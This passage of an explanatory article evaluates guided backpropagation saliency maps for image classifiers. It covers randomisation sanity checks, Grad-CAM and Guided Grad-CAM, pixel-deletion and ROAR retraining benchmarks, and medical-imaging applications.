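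Noise no longer has an automatic advantage, since a map that is equally noisy before and after gets a value near zero. However, a histogram ignores where the scores are, so q would be zero if the highlighted area moved from a dog to a cat without changing the distribution of scores. Guided backpropagation could also get a higher value if a full copy of the photograph replaced a partial one and had a wider spread of scores. The weights would have caused that change, but it would not be evidence that the map explains a class.

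### The network matters too

Whether guided backpropagation passes can also depend on the activations in the network. Padmanabhan and colleagues randomised three object detectors and scored the changes in 15 images by eye, on points such as whether the texture changed and whether the random network's map still looked like edges. The scores for guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were:

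| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Higher scores mean more sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation got its best result on EfficientDet-D0, but that network has no ReLUs, so the method returned the true gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the random network's guided map had a checkerboard pattern. This also raised the SSIM, because the pattern stayed similar even as it shifted across the image when the weights changed.

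Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector matters more than the method. The evidence for this is limited because they used 15 images and partly subjective criteria. The method also clearly mattered on Faster R-CNN. Their results do show that an assessment of guided backpropagation means little unless it names the network.

### How researchers use the test now

The randomisation test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" while acknowledging Binder and colleagues' objections. Its results show that newer methods can also be insensitive to the upper layers. Maps from SplitLRP, one of the methods it introduces, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three fully connected layers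 of VGG-16 were randomised.

*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images from its four apple classes. When only the final classifier layer was randomized, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.75 for SmoothGrad and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. But SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.26 when the whole network was randomized, and it should have stayed high if the maps depended on the image alone. The lower layers, which were still trained when only the final layer was randomized, probably account for much of the similarity at that stage, as Binder and colleagues' argument would suggest. Guided backpropagation's maps for Inception v3 did not show a similar fall.

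In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation result one of the strongest empirical critiques of guided backpropagation. They present it as an experimental finding, not a theorem, and describe both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They also warn that results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset.

Its summary table, however, marks guided backpropagation as failing both tests, which leaves out the visible change in the shuffled-label maps. The table also cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* as evidence that the deconvnet fails, but that paper did not test the deconvnet. Better evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who found that the deconvnet map for a random network with max-pooling still showed a recognisable cat.

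## Does guided backpropagation mark the pixels that decide the class?

Guided maps usually highlight a prominent object, and deleting their strongest pixels can lower the class score a lot. But they show little about why the network predicted one class over another. Combining a guided map with one that does depend on the class adds some of this information, mostly about location.

### A case with a known answer

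Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a deep network, so Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, started from a linear model, where they could work it out. The input has two pixels:

x = (1, 0) · y + (1, 1) · ε.

Here y is the value the model should predict, and ε is a disturbance, such as a change in overall brightness, that affects both pixels equally. The weights (1, −1) recover y exactly, because (y + ε) − ε = y. If y = 2 and ε = 5, the pixels are 7 and 5, and the output is 7 − 5 = 2.

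Only the first pixel contains y, so the signal lies along (1, 0). The gradient is (1, −1), and guided backpropagation returns the same vector because a linear model has no ReLUs. Both pixels get the same magnitude even though the second has no information about y on its own.

The weights depend on the disturbance as well as the signal. If the disturbance were (1, 2) · ε, the weights would have to be (1, −½), although y would still be in the first pixel only. Finding the signal's direction takes data from many images, so a backward pass through the weights for one image can't supply it. If y and ε vary independently across those images, the first pixel's covariance with y equals the variance of y and the second pixel's is zero, which gives the direction (1, 0).

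Kindermans and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation don't give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model. But whether (1, −1) is wrong depends on whether the explanation should show which pixels contain evidence or which pixels influence the output. Setting the second pixel to zero changes the output from 2 to 7, so the model does rely on that pixel, but only to cancel the disturbance. A map can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, because comparing it with an object's location measures how well it marks evidence, while deleting pixels measures how well it marks influence.

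### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted maps that were both detailed and specific to a class. Guided backpropagation maps were detailed but not class-specific. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" looked nearly identical.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolution layer. Write Aₖ for the feature maps there, S for the logit of the chosen class and Z for the number of positions in a feature map. The method first averages the true gradient over each feature map, then uses the averages as weights:

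αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j),

L = max(Σₖ αₖAₖ, 0).

The weight αₖ is negative if the feature counts against the class. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps before removing negative values, so evidence for and against the class can cancel. Guided backpropagation prevents much of this cancellation.

For VGG-16, L has only 14 × 14 cells, each covering about 16 × 16 pixels of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Earlier layers give finer maps, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that on a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM located objects worse at every earlier layer, and for most layers it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the photograph. They attribute this to averaging, which gives every position the same weights, so the map can't separate cats from dogs if the features at that layer respond to both.

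Selvaraju and colleagues therefore took the fine detail from guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges L to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided map. Replacing guided backpropagation with the deconvnet gave similar results with more artefacts.

### Where the fine detail comes from

In this example, pixels 1 and 2 show a cat, and pixels 3 and 4 show a dog. The guided map is the same for every class, and the Grad-CAM map is constant over each animal.

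| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map, any class | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, "tiger cat" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, "tiger cat" | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, "Persian cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, "Persian cat" | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, "boxer" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Product, "boxer" | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The product highlights the right animal only because of Grad-CAM. Within the cat, pixel 1 is five times as strong as pixel 2 for both breeds, because Grad-CAM multiplies the two pixels by the same number. The two cat pictures are therefore identical after scaling for display.

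In a real photograph, the enlarged Grad-CAM map varies gradually across the image and the guided map varies slightly with the class, but the outlines still come from the guided map. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Guided Grad-CAM highlights a tiger cat's stripes, which matter for recognising that kind of cat. Stripes are also strong edges, which a guided map tends to draw whatever the class. To show that the stripes were evidence for "tiger cat", one would have to show that they faded when the map was computed for an unstriped breed. Guided Grad-CAM also fails the model randomisation test because its outlines come from the guided map.

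### Did the combination work better?

Selvaraju and colleagues measured localisation by drawing a box around the largest bright area of each Grad-CAM map. On the ImageNet validation photographs, the error for VGG-16's top prediction was 56.51% with Grad-CAM and 61.12% with the true gradient and GrabCut. The 30.38% of photographs that the network misclassified count as errors in both figures. Among the photographs it classified correctly, the box was therefore right about 62% of the time with Grad-CAM and 56% with the gradient.

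They also tried the guided rule inside Grad-CAM, in place of the true gradient. When the test used one crop per photograph, the localisation error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, but the maps for "tiger cat" became less specific to the cat. The error can fall even as the maps become less specific because most ImageNet photographs contain only one labelled class.

To test class sensitivity directly, they showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which class each map depicted. Each map came from a photograph with objects of exactly two classes. There were 90 combinations of photograph and class, and each map received nine answers.

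| Map | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvnet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Guessing would give 50%, and with only 90 combinations, the result for guided backpropagation is compatible with guessing. Multiplying by Grad-CAM helped, but viewers still chose the wrong class for almost four maps in ten. The product worked equally well with either detailed map, as one would expect if the class information came from Grad-CAM.

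In a second study, 54 workers saw maps from AlexNet and VGG-16 for photographs that both networks had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. Ratings ran from −2 to 2, with positive values favouring VGG-16, the more accurate network. The average was 1.00 with guided maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided maps helped people pick the better network, but viewers may have preferred the tidier picture, and the study compared only one pair of networks.

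The third test measured how much the class score changed when patches of 2,510 photographs were hidden. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Adding the guided map's detail to Grad-CAM thus raised the correlation by only 0.007. The detail might be more accurate than this suggests, because hiding whole patches can't test individual edges, but the experiment provides no evidence that it is.

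### Class information hidden by normalisation

Gu and Tresp argue that guided maps do contain class information, but that the usual scaling for display hides it. They retrained a VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC and compared the guided maps for each pair of classes present in photographs showing objects of several classes. Almost exactly the same pixels were active in both maps, but the average values differed by up to 80% of the larger average.

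A difference in the maps' averages is weak evidence that they highlight different pixels. If the maps are rescaled copies of one picture, as Nie and colleagues suggest, their averages can differ widely while the pattern stays the same.

The enhancement that Gu and Tresp propose is a better test, because it removes differences in scale. It divides each map by the sum of its values, subtracts the map of a competing class m from that of the chosen class k, and discards negative results:

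D = max(sₖ/|sₖ| − sₘ/|sₘ|, 0),

where |s| is the sum. They do this separately for the red, green and blue channels, since otherwise a channel that is much stronger for one class could vanish or dominate.

Suppose the map for "dog" is (0, 6, 3, 1) and the map for "cat" is (0, 8, 8, 4). Dividing each map by its sum gives (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), so the enhanced dog map is (0, 0.2, 0, 0). If the cat map were (0, 12, 6, 2), twice the dog map, the enhanced map would be zero everywhere.

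With this change, adversarial attacks altered the maps. For a photograph of a vulture, the enhanced map highlighted the head when the attack failed and the wings when it made the network classify the bird as a kite. Gu and Tresp also altered the highlighted pixels in successfully attacked images to try to weaken the attack. Using the enhanced maps to choose these pixels restored more of VGG-16's accuracy than using the other methods. So the differences between guided maps contain some usable class information, at least for these images.

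Gu and Tresp say that the enhanced map explains the difference between two logits. As noted earlier, subtracting one logit's map from the other's gives exactly the map of their difference for true gradients, but not exactly for guided maps.

This is compatible with Rebuffi and colleagues' finding that guided maps for the most and least likely classes have a correlation close to 1. Two maps that are nearly the same can still have small, consistent differences. Subtracting one map from the other removes what they share and leaves those differences, along with any noise.

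The same comparison suggests that contrast is useful more generally. Excitation backprop, which passes positive contributions back through the layers, also had a correlation close to 1. A contrastive version, which subtracts a competing signal, came closest to 0, the value that Rebuffi and colleagues considered ideal. Grad-CAM's correlation was negative. They attribute this to the way Grad-CAM sums signed values, which reveals that the network has learned opposing evidence for the two classes.

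They also offer a general remedy, meta-saliency, which takes one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map. This reduced the correlation for nearly every method, but the map is then computed from a slightly altered network.

### Pointing at one object among several

The pointing game has a harder version that makes class sensitivity matter more. It uses only photographs in which the chosen class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Rebuffi and colleagues tested each method at several layers and reported its best layer. The scores are percentages:

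| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, hard | VGG-16, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 | 67.9 | 53.0 |
| True gradient, largest magnitude | 83.9 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| Gradient × activation | 90.2 | 81.9 | 74.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 | 82.3 | 74.0 |
| Centre of photograph | 69.6 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

On the ResNet-50, guided backpropagation's score fell by 14.4 points on the hard photographs and Grad-CAM's fell by 8.0. A map that marks the most prominent object regardless of class would show this kind of drop. But the true gradient's score fell almost as much as guided backpropagation's, and the objects in the hard photographs are also smaller, so insensitivity to class can't explain the whole drop.

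In Fong and colleagues' test on a ResNet-50, guided backpropagation beat the true gradient when both were computed at the pixels. That advantage disappeared in this test, where each method could use its best layer. Guided backpropagation still scored well above a baseline that always picks the centre of the photograph, so its maps contain information about where objects are.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

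Guided backpropagation does better in tests that delete pixels and measure the change in the class score. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp took the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, replaced the 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values, and measured how much the correct class's score fell.

| Patch chosen by | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
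|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| True gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |
| Best contrastive method | 0.2093 | 0.3913 |

On VGG-16, the patch chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the class score the most. Yet the same paper argues that guided maps don't distinguish between classes. Both findings can be true if, as Zheng and colleagues suggest, the marked pixels affect the network's output in general. The same patch might lower the scores of many other classes just as much, but the test doesn't measure this.

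A stricter test would use a photograph of a dog and a cat and check whether covering the patch chosen for "dog" lowers the dog score more than the cat score. A map that ignored the class would choose the same patch for both animals, so if they were far apart, the patch could be right for at most one of them.

The FORGrad paper uses a similar procedure and reports good faithfulness scores for guided backpropagation. These scores also show that the marked pixels influence the predicted class, but not that their influence is specific to that class.

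### Deleting pixels and retraining

As with the noise patches discussed earlier, part of the fall after deletion may be a reaction to unfamiliar images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest scores, with the average colour.
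3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.

If the map found the important pixels, a new network trained with those pixels removed should be less accurate. Hooker and colleagues ran this test with ResNet-50 on three datasets, training five networks for each setting. They compared the maps with a random choice of pixels and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

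With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original ImageNet network's accuracy was 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike its training images.

An artificial dataset shows how this can make a bad map look good. It had 16 inputs, of which only four contained information about the label, plus a disturbance spread across all 16. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the worst possible order. The fixed model's accuracy still fell quickly, because it had been using those inputs to cancel the disturbance, like the second pixel in the linear example. A retrained model lost no accuracy until they began removing the informative inputs, because the remaining inputs were enough to cancel the disturbance.

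The next table shows the accuracy of networks retrained on images with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy means the removed pixels mattered more. SquareGrad here uses 15 noisy copies of each image.

| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random choice | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
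| True gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SquareGrad, true gradient | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| SquareGrad, guided backpropagation | 15.53% | 24.95% | 5.21% |

By this measure, guided maps were worse than both a random choice and an edge detector that uses no network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar result on CIFAR-10. With guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed, while Grad-CAM identified pixels that clearly mattered.

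Hooker and colleagues write that guided backpropagation did worse than random removal at every level, but in their full results, removing the top 10% of pixels in the guided maps did slightly more damage than removing 10% at random on all three datasets. On Birdsnap, for example, accuracy was 58.47% against 60.11%. This fits the patch experiment, which also tested only the top of the ranking. The strongest pixels in guided maps matter somewhat, but the maps rank the rest poorly.

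### Is retraining fair to a sharp map?

The sign of the scores accounts for part of the poor result. The test ranked a guided map's negative values last, so the pixels with the most negative values remained even after it removed 90% of the image. These pixels often lie beside edges. Ranking by magnitude instead improved guided backpropagation's result by 8.43% with 90% of pixels removed, and made the three basic methods slightly better than random.

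A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. This matters especially for guided backpropagation because it highlights outlines, and deleting an outline leaves a gap of the same shape. On Birdsnap, accuracy with guided maps rose from 55.47% to 59.76% as the share of removed pixels grew from 50% to 90%. Removing more of a photograph can't add information about the bird, so the network probably found the pattern of gaps, the surviving edges or both easier to use.

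Neighbouring pixels are also redundant. Removing a thin edge leaves the colours on both sides, which still show where it was, whereas removing a compact patch takes out the edge and its surroundings. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that smoothing its own maps improved their retraining results to the level of Grad-CAM. Hooker and colleagues noticed that removing the pixels SquareGrad ranked highest tended to remove whole objects, but they left open why squaring and averaging help so much.

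Finally, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps, and it may find information that the original network ignored. Retraining measures how much useful information the remaining pixels hold for a new network, and only indirectly what the original network used. It is good evidence that guided maps don't single out all the information about a class, but weaker evidence about which pixels led the original network to a particular decision.

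### Chest X-rays

Medical images offer another kind of known answer, because doctors can outline the abnormality. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) tested maps on chest X-rays with boxes around signs of pneumonia. It measured how well the maps overlapped with the boxes and whether the overlap changed when the weights or labels were randomised. It also compared maps between networks with the same architecture and between networks with different ones.

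A larger study, Arun and colleagues' *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), tested eight saliency methods on images of pneumonia and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). All eight failed at least one criterion and located abnormalities less well than networks trained for that purpose. Five failed the model randomisation test on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images, so the result again depended on the task. Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network when location matters.

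If guided backpropagation maps largely redraw the X-ray, two networks will produce similar maps even if they rely on different parts of the image. High repeatability between networks could therefore be a sign that the maps redraw the X-ray rather than mark the pixels that decide the class.

A later glaucoma study, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, describes another chest X-ray benchmark of seven methods. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. But a mismatch can arise either because the map is wrong about the network or because the network is using something other than the abnormality, such as a marker at the edge of the image.

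In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the label. Training a network to keep its gradient map on the clothing raised the share of the map there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer worked rose by at most 1.6 points. Although the experiments didn't include guided backpropagation, the finding applies to any test that scores a map by its overlap with the expected object, because such overlap makes a map plausible without showing that the network relies on the object.

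### Use in medicine today

Guided backpropagation still appears in papers, though it is no longer a default choice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (da Silva, Arrais and colleagues, 2023) covers 32 papers on medical images from 2020 onwards, and its summary names the method for only one, on ultrasound images of knuckles and hearts. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* (January 2026) still describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM in its overview of interpretability methods.

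*Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial* rejected guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as unreliable for explaining the predicted class, citing the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues. It instead used the true gradient and Grad-CAM to find the parts of a lung scan that contributed to a predicted risk of death.

Earlier applications had mixed results. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* reports that Gao and Noble used guided backpropagation in 2017 to locate the fetal heartbeat in ultrasound images. The maps stayed consistent as the heart's size, position and contrast varied. Böhle and colleagues found the method less effective than others at showing signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

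In the heartbeat task, a useful map only has to find one structure, and an expert can check its position directly. The Alzheimer's task requires a map that shows how a diseased brain differs from a healthy one. The outline of a brain is of little use for this because every scan contains one, and guided maps largely lack information about what distinguishes the two classes.

The survey also lists figures that are easy to misread, such as an accuracy of 99.0% for a study of heart images that used guided backpropagation. This is the accuracy of the network, since guided backpropagation doesn't classify anything. A highly accurate network can have an uninformative saliency map, so the figure is no reason to trust the map.

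A guided map can still suggest something to investigate, such as the wine glass in Joshi and Guerzhoy's misclassified photograph, but the evidence has to come from a further experiment. Selvaraju and colleagues did this with Grad-CAM for a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. The maps suggested that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and the researchers found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.
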